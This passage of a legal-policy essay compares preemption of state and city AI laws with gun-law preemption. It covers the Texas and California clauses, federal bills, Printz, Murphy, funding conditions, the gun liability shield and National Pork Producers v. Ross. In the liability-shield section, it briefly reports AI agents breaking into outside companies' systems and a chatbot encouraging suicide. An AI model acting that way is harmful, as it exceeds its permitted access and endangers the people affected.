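That sentence is very broad. The act defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions or recommendations, which would cover most hiring software and probably most rent-setting software. The sentence has no exceptions or start date, so it voids existing ordinances as well as new ones.

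The preemption clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much narrower. It overrides only local laws that were adopted since the start of 2025 and written specifically to govern how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not stop a California city from regulating hiring tools, rent software or facial recognition.

| City rule | Under the Texas clause | Under the California clause | Under the federal FRONTIER Act |
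|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits of hiring tools | Void | Unaffected | Should survive, as a rule on use |
| Ban on rent-setting software | Void if the software counts as AI | Unaffected | Should survive, as a rule on use |
| Ban on facial recognition by the city's own police | Unclear | Unaffected | Should survive, as a rule on use |
| Safety reports from frontier developers | Unclear, since the clause covers only "use" | Void | Barred |

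At least for the use of AI, the Texas clause most resembles absolute gun statutes such as Florida's. California's clause resembles the specific kind, such as the state's short list of gun subjects that cities may not regulate.

California's SB 53 bars cities from requiring frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, but it imposes that requirement statewide. The ban on city rules also has a practical purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so without the ban, one city council could have written rules for much of the industry.

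Texas preempts more local regulation and replaces less of it with state rules. Its act forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate." If Houston copied New York's Local Law 144, which requires audits that measure disparate impact, the state act would void the ordinance without imposing a duty to replace it. Cities have no part in enforcing the act. Only the Texas attorney general can bring a case under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

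Neither clause fines a city or its officials for passing a forbidden rule. The Texas act's large penalties, up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured, apply to those who break its rules on AI. But a separate Texas statute from 2023 lets people sue a city over local rules in fields that the state's Business and Commerce Code occupies, and recover their legal fees if they win. The AI act is part of that code. This remedy is closer to Kentucky's rule on legal fees than to Florida's personal fines.

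Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires government restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A court would have to assess each restriction separately, whereas the Texas clause voids a city rule regardless of the reasons for it.

Texas cities may still have some room to regulate matters closely related to AI, as Philadelphia had with gun parts. A city could forbid landlords to share private rent data with each other by any means, without mentioning software, though a company could argue that the rule's real target was its algorithm. *The Austin Chronicle* suggests a larger loss, describing cities coping with the water and power demands of AI data centres without authority over the technology behind them. But the clause covers the use of AI systems and does not mention land, water or electricity. A limit on how much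 water a building may draw applies whatever the computers inside are doing.

### Losing the same power twice

The main federal bills apply to cities as well as states. The 2025 moratorium named political subdivisions, and so does the FRONTIER Act. If a bill mentioned only states, a city could argue that Congress had not preempted its rules.

The FRONTIER Act would bar California cities from much of the regulation that SB 53 already bars. San Francisco could then regulate frontier developers only if Congress repealed the federal clause or let it lapse and California also repealed its own. Legislatures have rarely repealed preemption of local gun rules.

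Congress could produce a worse outcome by blocking a state's AI rules while leaving in place the state's ban on city rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but a federal statute that voided its duties on developers would not necessarily void its separate sentence about cities. The same could happen in Texas without a court ruling. Governor Greg Abbott signed the AI act while the Senate was still debating the moratorium, which threatened states' federal money. In a statement filed with the signed *H.B. No. 149*, he promised that if federal law prohibited state enforcement of AI rules, state agencies would act to ensure that "federal funding will not be compromised." Texas might then have stopped enforcing its act, but the clause against city rules would have remained in effect without enforcement.

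Most city rules would survive the narrower federal bills. New York City's Local Law 144 looks like a rule on the use of AI because it puts its duties on employers, which it does partly because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. The moratorium would have threatened the law much more, since it covered "automated decision systems" by name.

### A city's own police, purchases and buildings

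Texas's preemption clause may void a city's order that its police not use facial recognition, even though the city is managing its own employees. The clause voids a "resolution" or "rule" on the use of AI and makes no exception for the city's own use.

Austin is relying on the more favorable reading of the act. In December 2025, a week before the act took effect, the city released a memorandum telling its manager to write internal standards for AI that include human oversight, a review of environmental effects and a promise of "no displacement without consultation" for workers. The city must also consult its employees' union before it adopts AI that could change their jobs. The Austin Chronicle presents this as a substitute for the regulation that the state no longer allows.

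A union official quoted in the article calls the measure a "resolution," the same word the statute uses. Still, Austin has a good argument that the preemption clause covers only rules for people outside city government. The act treats cities as users of AI, since it forbids them to give residents social scores and limits their use of biometric identification. A city can hardly follow those rules without instructing its staff.

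The gun cases are a reason not to assume that state preemption laws spare a city's rules for its own operations. When Palm Coast asked about keeping licensed guns out of its own buildings, Florida's attorney general cited the state's preemption statute. But Palm Coast's rule would have bound visitors, while Austin's AI rule binds only the city.

A city's purchasing decisions are better protected against federal preemption. Courts often treat a government that is buying something as a customer rather than a regulator. In 1993 the US Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency insist on a union agreement for the clean-up of Boston Harbor, although federal labour law preempts most state rules on such matters. In 1986 it had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish them. By the same logic,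 a city could probably decline to buy facial recognition if a federal AI law did not address such decisions. It would have more trouble refusing to buy office software from any company that sold facial recognition to someone else.

This reasoning offers little protection against a state, which can simply tell its cities what they may buy.

### One rule or many

The National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, opposed the 2025 moratorium as a threat to local authority. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), from New York City's elected public advocate, makes the more modest case that states and cities are working out AI rules on their own because there is no comprehensive national law.

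Business lawyers tend to take the opposite view. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) lists the ban on local rules among the features meant to make the act friendlier to innovation. The worry is cost, because if twenty cities each required a bias audit with its own method, a national employer might have to pay for twenty audits of one program.

Gun owners complain that they may break a local rule by accident, since a driver with a pistol may cross a city line without noticing. An employer knows where its offices are, and Local Law 144 applies to jobs based in or reporting to an office in New York, so the employer's problem is instead the cost of complying with several rules. A state could solve most of this problem by setting a single audit method and letting each city decide whether to require the audit.

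## Why Congress cannot treat states as states treat cities

Texas could void its cities' AI rules without giving a reason or replacing them, because a state creates its cities and can usually take back the power it gave them, even when they have home rule.

Congress did not create the states, and under the Tenth Amendment they keep the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to them. To displace a state law, Congress must use a power that the Constitution grants it. For AI, that is mainly the power over interstate commerce, according to a commentary quoted in *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, an article on AI and the Commerce Clause. Companies sell AI across the country, so Congress should have little trouble showing that it has this power.

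In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun near a school was not commerce. Congress rewrote the ban to cover guns that had moved in interstate commerce, and it uses similar wording in other gun laws. A state legislature does not need a connection to commerce to void a city's gun rule.

Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order states to legislate, refrain from legislating or enforce federal programmes, even on subjects within its own power. One of the leading cases on the rule is about handguns.

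### *Printz v. United States*

The Brady Act of 1993 required background checks on people buying handguns and gave the attorney general until November 1998 to build a national computer system to run them. Until then, local police chiefs and sheriffs had to make a "reasonable effort" to find out within five business days whether a purchase would be illegal, as Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States* explains. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, objected to doing this work for the federal government.

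The Supreme Court ruled for the sheriffs in 1997 by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress regulate individuals, not states, and that federal power would grow "immeasurably" if Congress could use the police of all fifty states at no cost to itself. He refused to weigh the benefits of background checks against the burden on sheriffs. A strong national interest in AI safety would therefore not save a similar federal order to state or local officials about AI.

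The ruling protects city and county officers as well as state ones, so a sheriff can refuse an order from Congress but not the same order from their own state. Washington State, for example, could require its police to run background checks on rifle buyers.

Congress may still ask states for help or pay them for it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a concurrence quoted in Ballotpedia's *Printz v. United States*, noted that Congress could continue the Brady checks "on a contractual basis with the States". The FRONTIER Act stays within this limit because it lets state attorneys general choose whether to enforce its penalties.

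### *Murphy v. NCAA*

*Printz* concerned a federal order to act, whereas an AI preemption clause forbids states from acting. Until 2018 it was unclear whether that difference mattered constitutionally.

A 1992 federal law made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" sports betting, but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalised sports betting at casinos and racetracks in 2012. The major sports leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state tried again by repealing parts of its ban, and lost again in the lower courts.

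The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) reversed those rulings. The leagues had argued that Congress may not make a state pass a law but may stop it from passing one. Justice Samuel Alito called this distinction "empty", reasoning that ordering one state to keep its ban on betting intrudes on that state as much as ordering another to adopt a ban.

Taken literally, this reasoning would threaten many ordinary preemption clauses, which say that no state may enforce certain laws. Alito avoided that result by looking at what a clause does for private people and companies. To preempt state law, a federal provision must meet two requirements:

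- It must use a power that the Constitution gives Congress.
- It must be best read as regulating private actors, either by restricting them or by giving them a right.

The ban on authorising sports betting failed the second requirement because it neither gave anyone a right to take bets nor forbade anyone to take them. The 1978 airline law meets it, even though its text reads like an order to the states. Alito read the law as giving airlines a federal right to set their prices, routes and services, subject only to federal rules.

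States responded quickly to the decision. Seven years later, 38 of them allowed sports betting, according to SCOTUSblog.

### Would a bare moratorium survive?

No court has applied *Murphy* to an AI moratorium, because Congress has never passed one. Lawyers disagree about whether the ten-year moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have been constitutional.

Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that the moratorium was clearly commandeering rather than preemption, because it put no duties on AI companies and gave them no explicit rights. The airline law, by contrast, was part of a detailed federal system for regulating aviation. The article warns that if every ban on state laws counted as a right for the companies those laws would have covered, there would be no difference between preemption and commandeering.

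In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, takes the opposite view, while calling preemption without federal rules a bad idea. Riggs points out that airlines must still obey some state laws under the airline law, such as those against prostitution, even though these limit the "services" an airline can sell. The airline law gives airlines a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state law, and Congress could give AI companies a similar right.

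Riggs also argues that Congress can create a right without accompanying regulations. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts, without setting rules for how to make them. Under the Dormant Commerce Clause, courts already void some state laws on subjects where Congress has not acted, so Congress should be able to do the same by statute.

Riggs has the stronger argument, partly because *Murphy* would still bar some federal laws under it. The betting law required states to keep restricting people, which nobody could describe as a right for those people. A moratorium would stop states from restricting companies, so it makes sense to describe it as a right for those companies.

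Two of Alito's reasons for the anti-commandeering rule also apply weakly to a moratorium. He worried that Congress could shift the cost of regulation onto states and leave voters unsure which government to blame. But a state spends little on a law it cannot enforce, and its legislators could tell voters that Congress had blocked them. Alito's other reason, that dividing power between governments protects liberty, counts more heavily against a ten-year moratorium.

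The outcome would still be uncertain. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) expects judges to hesitate when Congress removes state rules and leaves "an empty field". Judges might also avoid the constitutional question by reading a moratorium narrowly, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it displaces core state powers. Hung finds the House's terms vague.

Supporters of a moratorium can point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. But according to Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, some scholars believe *Murphy* would invalidate even a narrow ban of that kind.

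Better wording would help, and Riggs suggests a statute that makes everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date. Even then, Congress would struggle to block a state's rules for its own staff. A state law that bars the state police from using facial recognition does not regulate any private company, so a federal ban on such laws would look much more like an order to the state.

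### Bills that put duties on developers

The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act are much easier to defend constitutionally because both put duties on developers, so they plainly regulate private actors. Their preemption clauses would protect developers from additional state requirements. Alito described federal immigration law in the same way, as requiring foreigners to register with the federal government and giving them a right to be free of any other registration requirement.

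Federal duties do not make an order to a state constitutional, however. Riggs notes that Congress already regulated gun sales heavily when the Court decided *Printz*, yet the Court struck down the order to sheriffs. Congress could make SB 53 unenforceable, but it could not order California's legislature to repeal it.

The same limit applies to a federal floor. The SAFE AI Act would have to impose its minimum duties directly on developers, because Congress cannot require state legislatures to adopt them. Congress could offer states a choice, as it did with surface coal mining, where a state could run its own programme to federal standards or leave regulation to a federal agency. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 1981. Under a similar AI law, California could supervise frontier developers if its rules met the federal minimum, and the Commerce Department would supervise them otherwise.

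Sponsors should also plan for a court striking down part of a bill. After striking down the ban on authorising betting, the *Murphy* majority threw out the rest of the statute because it thought Congress would not have wanted the remaining parts on their own. If a court struck down an AI bill's preemption clause, developers could argue that the safety duties they had accepted in exchange should be struck down too. GovInfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* shows that the federal gun code has a section that keeps the rest of its chapter in force if a court invalidates one provision. An AI bill could include the same protection.

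### Paying states to give up their laws

Congress can often use conditions on federal funding to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. In 1984 it decided to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition by seven votes to two.

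The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal funding must serve the general welfare, be clearly stated, relate to the purpose of the funding and not require a state to do anything unconstitutional. The pressure must also stop short of compulsion, as it did for South Dakota, which stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that the Affordable Care Act compelled states to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because states that refused risked losing all their federal Medicaid money. That money made up more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. *Algorithmic Supremacy*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, puts the limit on funding conditions at the point where a state has no choice but to accept them.

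If Congress had threatened more than a quarter of a state's general budget, as Arizona did with Tucson's, the threat would easily have failed this test.

The White House's threat to withhold broadband money over AI laws involves far less money than Medicaid. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for the funds at risk, an average of about $375 million for each of 56 states and territories. Losing that money would hurt, but the amount is small enough that coercion is probably not a state's best argument.

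States have better arguments against conditions on federal grants. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, compares these grants to contracts and questions whether a state consents if officials take back money and then attach new terms to it. An agency also needs authority from Congress to impose conditions. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department, which had required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. According to Bullock, the court found that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause.

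Congress could solve the authority problem by writing the condition into a statute. The last drafts of the 2025 moratorium also made states' consent more genuine by putting broadband money at risk only for states that accepted a share of a new $500 million fund.

But funding conditions are a poor way to get uniform rules. Bullock quotes two critics of the moratorium, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. The states with the most important frontier AI laws would therefore be the most likely to keep them.

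### Which gun penalties Congress could copy

Congress could use only some of the penalties that states have attached to gun preemption.

| Penalty in state gun laws | Against a state or its officials | Against a city or its officials |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees for a successful plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Damages for the plaintiff | No, if a private company sues under a law based on the commerce power | Probably |
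| Fines or criminal charges for voting for a rule | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Removal from office | No | No |
| Loss of government money | Only as a grant condition within the limits of *Dole* and *NFIB* | Only as a grant condition |

If Congress copied Florida's fines on council members and fined a California state senator for voting for an AI law, it would be directly trying to control a state legislature. Alito compared the betting law to federal officers sitting in state legislatures and stopping votes, and a fine for voting would be even closer to that than the betting law was. Congress also cannot remove state or local officials, because their jobs exist under state law.

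Damages are the one penalty for which federal law treats states and cities very differently. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot use its commerce power to let private parties sue states for money. Cities have no such immunity, and in 1989 the Court let a taxi company seek damages from Los Angeles under a federal civil rights statute for interfering with the company's rights under federal labour law.

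An AI company might therefore be able to collect damages from San Francisco for enforcing a preempted rule, but not from California for enforcing an identical one. Riggs's suggested wording would make lawsuits against cities easier, because a company's case gets stronger the more clearly Congress describes preemption as a right for companies.

### How Congress treats state gun laws

Federal gun statutes are a closer precedent for the AI bills than Florida's preemption of Miami's gun rules, which is a poor guide to what Congress may do to a state. Congress wrote those statutes under the same constitutional limits that apply to the AI bills. They mostly leave state law alone and override it for particular people or kinds of lawsuit.

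#### A clause that preserves state law

Under section 927 of the federal criminal code, which Congress last amended in 1968, federal gun law displaces a state law only when the two are in "direct and positive conflict" and cannot be reconciled. This is largely why California and Texas can have such different gun laws while both are subject to the same federal ones.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act could use language like Section 927's to protect stricter state laws. Without it, a company might argue that the federal rules were so thorough that Congress must have meant to exclude state ones. But Section 927 covers only its own chapter of the code, so a copy of it in a new AI law would not stop the Federal Trade Commission from arguing that its older statute preempts Colorado's law.

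#### Travellers and police officers

Since 1986, section 926A has protected people who transport guns through states with strict gun laws. The protection applies only if they may legally possess and carry the gun both where they start and where they are going. During the trip, the gun must be unloaded, and both the gun and the ammunition must be out of reach. A Pennsylvanian can therefore drive through New York to Vermont with an unloaded pistol in the trunk, regardless of New York's pistol rules.

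The right is narrow. Gregg Revell, a traveller from Utah, missed a connecting flight in Newark and took his luggage, which contained a handgun, to a hotel overnight. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the right did not cover him because the gun had been within his reach during the stay.

Section 926B, enacted in 2004, goes further for police officers. According to GovInfo, a qualified officer with identification may carry a concealed gun in any state. States can still ban guns on government property and let private owners ban them on their own property.

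Without changing the rules for everyone else, both sections solve a specific problem for people who cross state lines. Congress could similarly let an AI developer satisfy every state's incident-reporting law with one report, or exempt a developer that has passed a federal audit from state audits. States would keep their other rules, including those on which AI systems their own agencies use. The audit exemption would depend on the quality of the federal audit, just as the police exemption depends on employers to authorise officers to carry guns.

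#### Concealed carry reciprocity

The Constitutional Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act, H.R. 38, would extend a similar right to civilians. A person eligible to carry a concealed gun in one state could do so in any other state that lets its own residents carry one, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Constitutional Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act of 2025* (2025).

The House Judiciary Committee approved H.R. 38 by a vote of 18–9 in March 2025, according to the National Association for Gun Rights' *U.S. House Judiciary Committee Advances Limited Reciprocity Bill Over Constitutional Carry*. The group had wanted a vote on a stronger bill. As of April 2026, the full House had still not voted on H.R. 38, according to Gun Carrier's *H.R. 38 Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first.

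Reciprocity would weaken the stricter state's rules without replacing them with federal ones. New York could keep its permit requirements for New Yorkers but would have to accept visitors from states that require no permit. The effect would be larger for AI. If every state had to accept a developer that complied with its home state's law, developers could move their headquarters to the state with the weakest law, whereas few people would move house to get an easier gun permit. The main AI bills avoid this problem by setting federal rules or leaving state ones in place.

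#### The liability shield

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 displaced more state gun law than any other act of Congress. Cities including New Orleans and Chicago had begun suing gun makers in 1998 over the costs of shootings. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022) bars anyone, including a state or city, from suing a gun maker or seller over harm that results from someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. Courts had to dismiss pending cases immediately.

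The act has six exceptions. Plaintiffs may still sue, for example, over a defective gun or over a sale to someone the seller should have known was dangerous. They may also sue a company that knowingly broke a state or federal law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. Everytown Law's *Is Your Lawsuit a Qualified Civil Liability Action*, a guide for lawyers, notes that the statute operates mainly through its definitions.

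A general state law can fit one of those exceptions. In 2019 Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School use the state's ordinary law against unfair trade practices to sue Remington over how it had advertised its rifle. The families settled for $73 million in 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would broaden the gun industry's immunity by rewriting the definitions, and would again order courts to dismiss pending cases.

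The shield helps Riggs's side of the moratorium argument. It took away rights to sue under state law and, by its own terms, created no federal ones in their place. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2008, partly because it did not require states to do anything. *Murphy* later made that reasoning unreliable, but the shield should still meet Alito's test because it gives private companies immunity. Opponents of a moratorium could answer that gun companies, unlike AI developers, already had to obey many federal rules.

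The White House's 2026 framework would similarly protect AI developers from state penalties when someone else uses their models to break the law. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot stop every fraud, and the threat of unlimited liability could keep useful models off the market.

But Just Security points out that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. The gun statute severely restricts such claims. If someone commits a crime by deliberately firing a defective gun, the statute treats the crime as the only cause of the injury. Under the same rule for AI, a fraud victim could not recover from a developer by proving that its safeguards were defective.

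Congress's reasons for shielding gun companies also apply less well to AI developers. Congress justified the shield partly by finding that federal, state and local laws already regulated guns heavily, but no comparable federal law governs AI models. It also meant the shield for products that "functioned as designed and intended". A pistol used in a robbery has usually worked as its maker intended, but a model has malfunctioned if it explains how to make a weapon after its developer trained it to refuse.

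Some AI harms involve no criminal user. When AI agents broke into outside companies' systems over the summer, no third party was misusing the agents. A shield copied from the gun statute would probably not cover those break-ins. It probably wouldn't cover a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged either, because suicide is generally not a crime.

If Congress wants to protect AI developers from lawsuits, it could limit that protection to developers that meet federal safety duties and include an exception, like the gun statute's, for companies that knowingly break the law. Developers would then have a financial reason to comply, and people harmed by those that didn't could still sue under state law.

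## Guns carried in one place, AI services supplied everywhere

Congress has the power to preempt most state AI laws, and those who think it should mainly argue that companies cannot keep up with fifty sets of rules. In the January 2026 memo that created its AI Litigation Task Force, the Department of Justice repeated the warning about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and said start-ups would find it especially hard to comply. Colorado's governor and attorney general have also said that state-by-state regulation poses "significant challenges" for the technology industry, according to Cooper and colleagues.

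State legislators made a similar complaint on behalf of travelling gun owners. But a gun owner has to follow only the carrying rules of the place they are in, while an AI company has to follow many states' rules at once because it serves customers in every state, often with the same model. In that respect, the patchwork argument is stronger for AI than for guns.

### How one state's rule spreads

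Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer usually trains one and sells access to it everywhere. If California made developers change how they train their models, people in Ohio would get the changed model too, although no Ohio legislator had voted for the requirement. California's limits on open carry, by contrast, don't affect how people carry guns in Ohio.

A rule spreads like this only if the company cannot easily treat one state's customers differently. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law against sending minors harmful material online, partly because websites at the time had no practical way to keep New Yorkers out. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) point out in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that websites now have one. Companies routinely locate their users to sell advertising, detect fraud and set prices, so they can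 also adjust a service to local law. A chatbot company could check ages in one state and not in another. Some users disguise their location, but a state can excuse companies that make reasonable efforts to locate them.

Knowing where a user is does not help a developer comply with a rule on training, because it has already trained the model by the time the user connects. The developer could fine-tune a separate version for one state, but that would not satisfy a rule about the original training.

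Disclosure rules also have effects nationwide, at much lower cost. Once a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with SB 53, people in every state can read it.

### Three deadlines and one real conflict

Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, and must report it in California, New York and Illinois. The table uses the deadlines the Future of Privacy Forum gives and assumes that all three laws are in force and that each deadline runs from discovery.

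| | Ordinary critical incident | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | March 16 | 9 a.m., March 2 |
| New York and Illinois | 9 a.m., March 4 | 9 a.m., March 4, at the latest |
| Deadline that satisfies all three | 9 a.m., March 4 | 9 a.m., March 2 |

The developer can obey all three laws by meeting the earliest deadline. It then gives up most of the 15 days California allows for investigating an ordinary incident, and an early report is more likely to be incomplete. It may also have to file three reports. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep information about their ownership on file with the state. These duties add work, but no state forbids what another requires.

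A real conflict would arise if one state required developers to train hiring models until they recommend men and women at similar rates, while another forbade developers to adjust a model's training because of sex. Developers could not comply with both laws by following the stricter one, because obeying either would mean breaking the other.

The dispute over Colorado's 2024 AI act shows how state AI laws could conflict. The act required companies to guard against unintended disparities, and the Justice Department argued that this would make them discriminate. If another state wrote the department's view into law, a developer might have to offer two versions of its model or leave one of the states. Even two versions would not be enough if the second state's law covered training anywhere in the country.

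The frontier laws don't seem to conflict in this way, since the differences the Future of Privacy Forum describes mostly concern deadlines, definitions and penalties.

Many rules on the use of AI are easier to follow state by state, or even city by city. An employer with offices in New York and Dallas can use the same hiring software in both, but arrange a bias audit and notify applicants, as Local Law 144 requires, only for its New York jobs. Portland's ban on facial recognition is closer still to a rule on carrying guns, because it applies to businesses' premises in the city. Hung notes that the ban exempts online interactions and the unlocking of personal devices. A chain of shops can comply by switching the software off in its Portland branches.

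### Estimates of compliance costs

Most of the available cost figures come from business groups, and few measure how much the differences between state laws add.

The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22 percent of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. But a single federal statute would also impose compliance costs. The case for preemption depends on how much each additional state's law adds to the cost of complying with the first, which this figure does not measure.

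A figure from Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce has the same weakness, because it covers the cost of one rule in one state. Crenshaw cites a projection that a 10-page rule on algorithms, written by California's privacy regulator, will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars.

The Chamber has also surveyed small businesses about differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology. CIO Dive reports that 65 percent worried about the resulting compliance and litigation costs, 14 percentage points more than in 2024. The survey is good evidence that the worry is growing, but it is not good evidence of what businesses have spent.

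*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, addresses the right problem, the lack of consistency. Engine warns that a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. It counts more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2026, though a bill costs a company little unless it becomes law. It also finds that legislators have moved from broad laws toward narrower ones on particular products and uses. Companies can more easily apply such rules state by state, but they may have to track more of them.

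The AEI think tank post *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* suggests that the total cost could reach billions of dollars, but calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable." It reports how many hours ChatGPT, Claude and Grok estimated that two sets of rules would require when asked to act as compliance officers. These estimates may be useful for planning, but they don't record what any company spent. Even the App Association told S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain."

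Fortune's opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every state while start-ups cannot. This is plausible for rules on hiring tools or chatbots, which can apply to small companies, but it is a weak argument against the frontier laws, because a start-up that builds an app on another company's model has not trained a frontier model. Engine, however, has argued that New York's RAISE Act would burden start-ups too. Developers could pass on their costs through higher prices, but writing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

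### *National Pork Producers v. Ross*

Even if Congress has not preempted a state law, companies can challenge it in court under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It mainly bans protectionist laws, such as those that favour local companies over competitors from elsewhere.

A court can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local ..." This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's requirement that farmers pack Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state.

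The leading recent case challenged Proposition 12, which California voters passed in 2018. It bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. The ban applies wherever farmers raise the pigs, and California imports almost all its pork. Producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent, and they sued.

Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) describes how the Supreme Court rejected the pork producers' two arguments. The producers first argued that states may almost never pass laws that in practice control commerce outside their borders. All nine justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behaviour outside the state.

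The producers' second argument relied on *Pike*, and it divided the justices:

- Gorsuch and three others found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Farmers could comply, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there.
- Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had plausibly shown one, but saw no way for a court to weigh it against the law's moral and health benefits.
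- Chief Justice John Roberts and three others also thought they had plausibly shown a substantial burden, and wanted a lower court to weigh it against the benefits.

Five justices therefore accepted that the burden could be substantial, and six believed courts could weigh it against the law's benefits. Only Roberts's group of four held both views, so Proposition 12 survived. The *Pike* test also survived, and a company with better evidence of harm to the national market might still win under it.

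In a separate opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Brett Kavanaugh made an argument that applies closely to AI. He argued that California was regulating farms across the country. The state buys about 13 percent of the country's pork, too much for many producers to give up, and they could not realistically separate pigs by destination. Gorsuch replied that if a state's large market made its law unconstitutional, voters in small states would have more power over what their shops sell than voters in large ones.

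### State AI laws after *Ross*

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Perault and Ramaswamy argue that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose out-of-state costs that far exceed their local benefits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

Bullock thinks the frontier laws would probably survive such a challenge. They do not favour local companies, and the Court pointed out in *Pike* that it was not dealing with a safety law. New York's legislature is responsible for judging whether the RAISE Act makes people safer, and Bullock doubts that a federal court would overrule that judgement. A law that burdened developers elsewhere but exempted local ones would probably fail.

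R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI differs from pork because pork producers had many ways to adapt. But the producers told the Court that separating their supply was impractical, and they still lost. The frontier laws also mostly require documents and reports, so a developer can comply without making a separate model for each state. R Street's argument is stronger against a law that would require changes to the model itself.

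California's position is better in one way than it was in the pork case. Most of Proposition 12's costs fell on farmers who could not vote in California. But OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state, so it would share in the loss if a law drove them away.

*The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) describes a disclosure law that burdens an open-source developer in another state who never meant to offer a product where the law applies. This may be the hardest case for a state. A pork producer could avoid California's Proposition 12 by not selling there, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download has less control over where it goes. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) argues that several parts of the Constitution besides the Dormant Commerce Clause forbid states to project their laws into other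 states. Kavanaugh raised the same possibility in *Ross*, but the Court did not decide it.

xAI's lawsuit against Colorado could have tested these arguments. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, the company claimed that the act reached development taking place entirely outside the state. No court ruled on the claim before Colorado replaced the act, and xAI made no similar claim in its later lawsuit against Minnesota, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows.

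Ramaswamy and Perault worry that judges rarely have good data on the costs and benefits of state AI laws. They propose that legislatures publish estimates with each bill and review those estimates after the bill passes, and that companies report their actual costs anonymously. Congress would need the same evidence to decide which state laws are worth voiding.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) criticises *Ross* but recognises that it moves these disputes from the courts to Congress and the executive branch. In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch likewise told the pork producers that they were free to ask Congress for a national rule. Members of Congress introduced at least four bills on the subject between 2015 and 2019, but none passed.

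### Guns that cross borders

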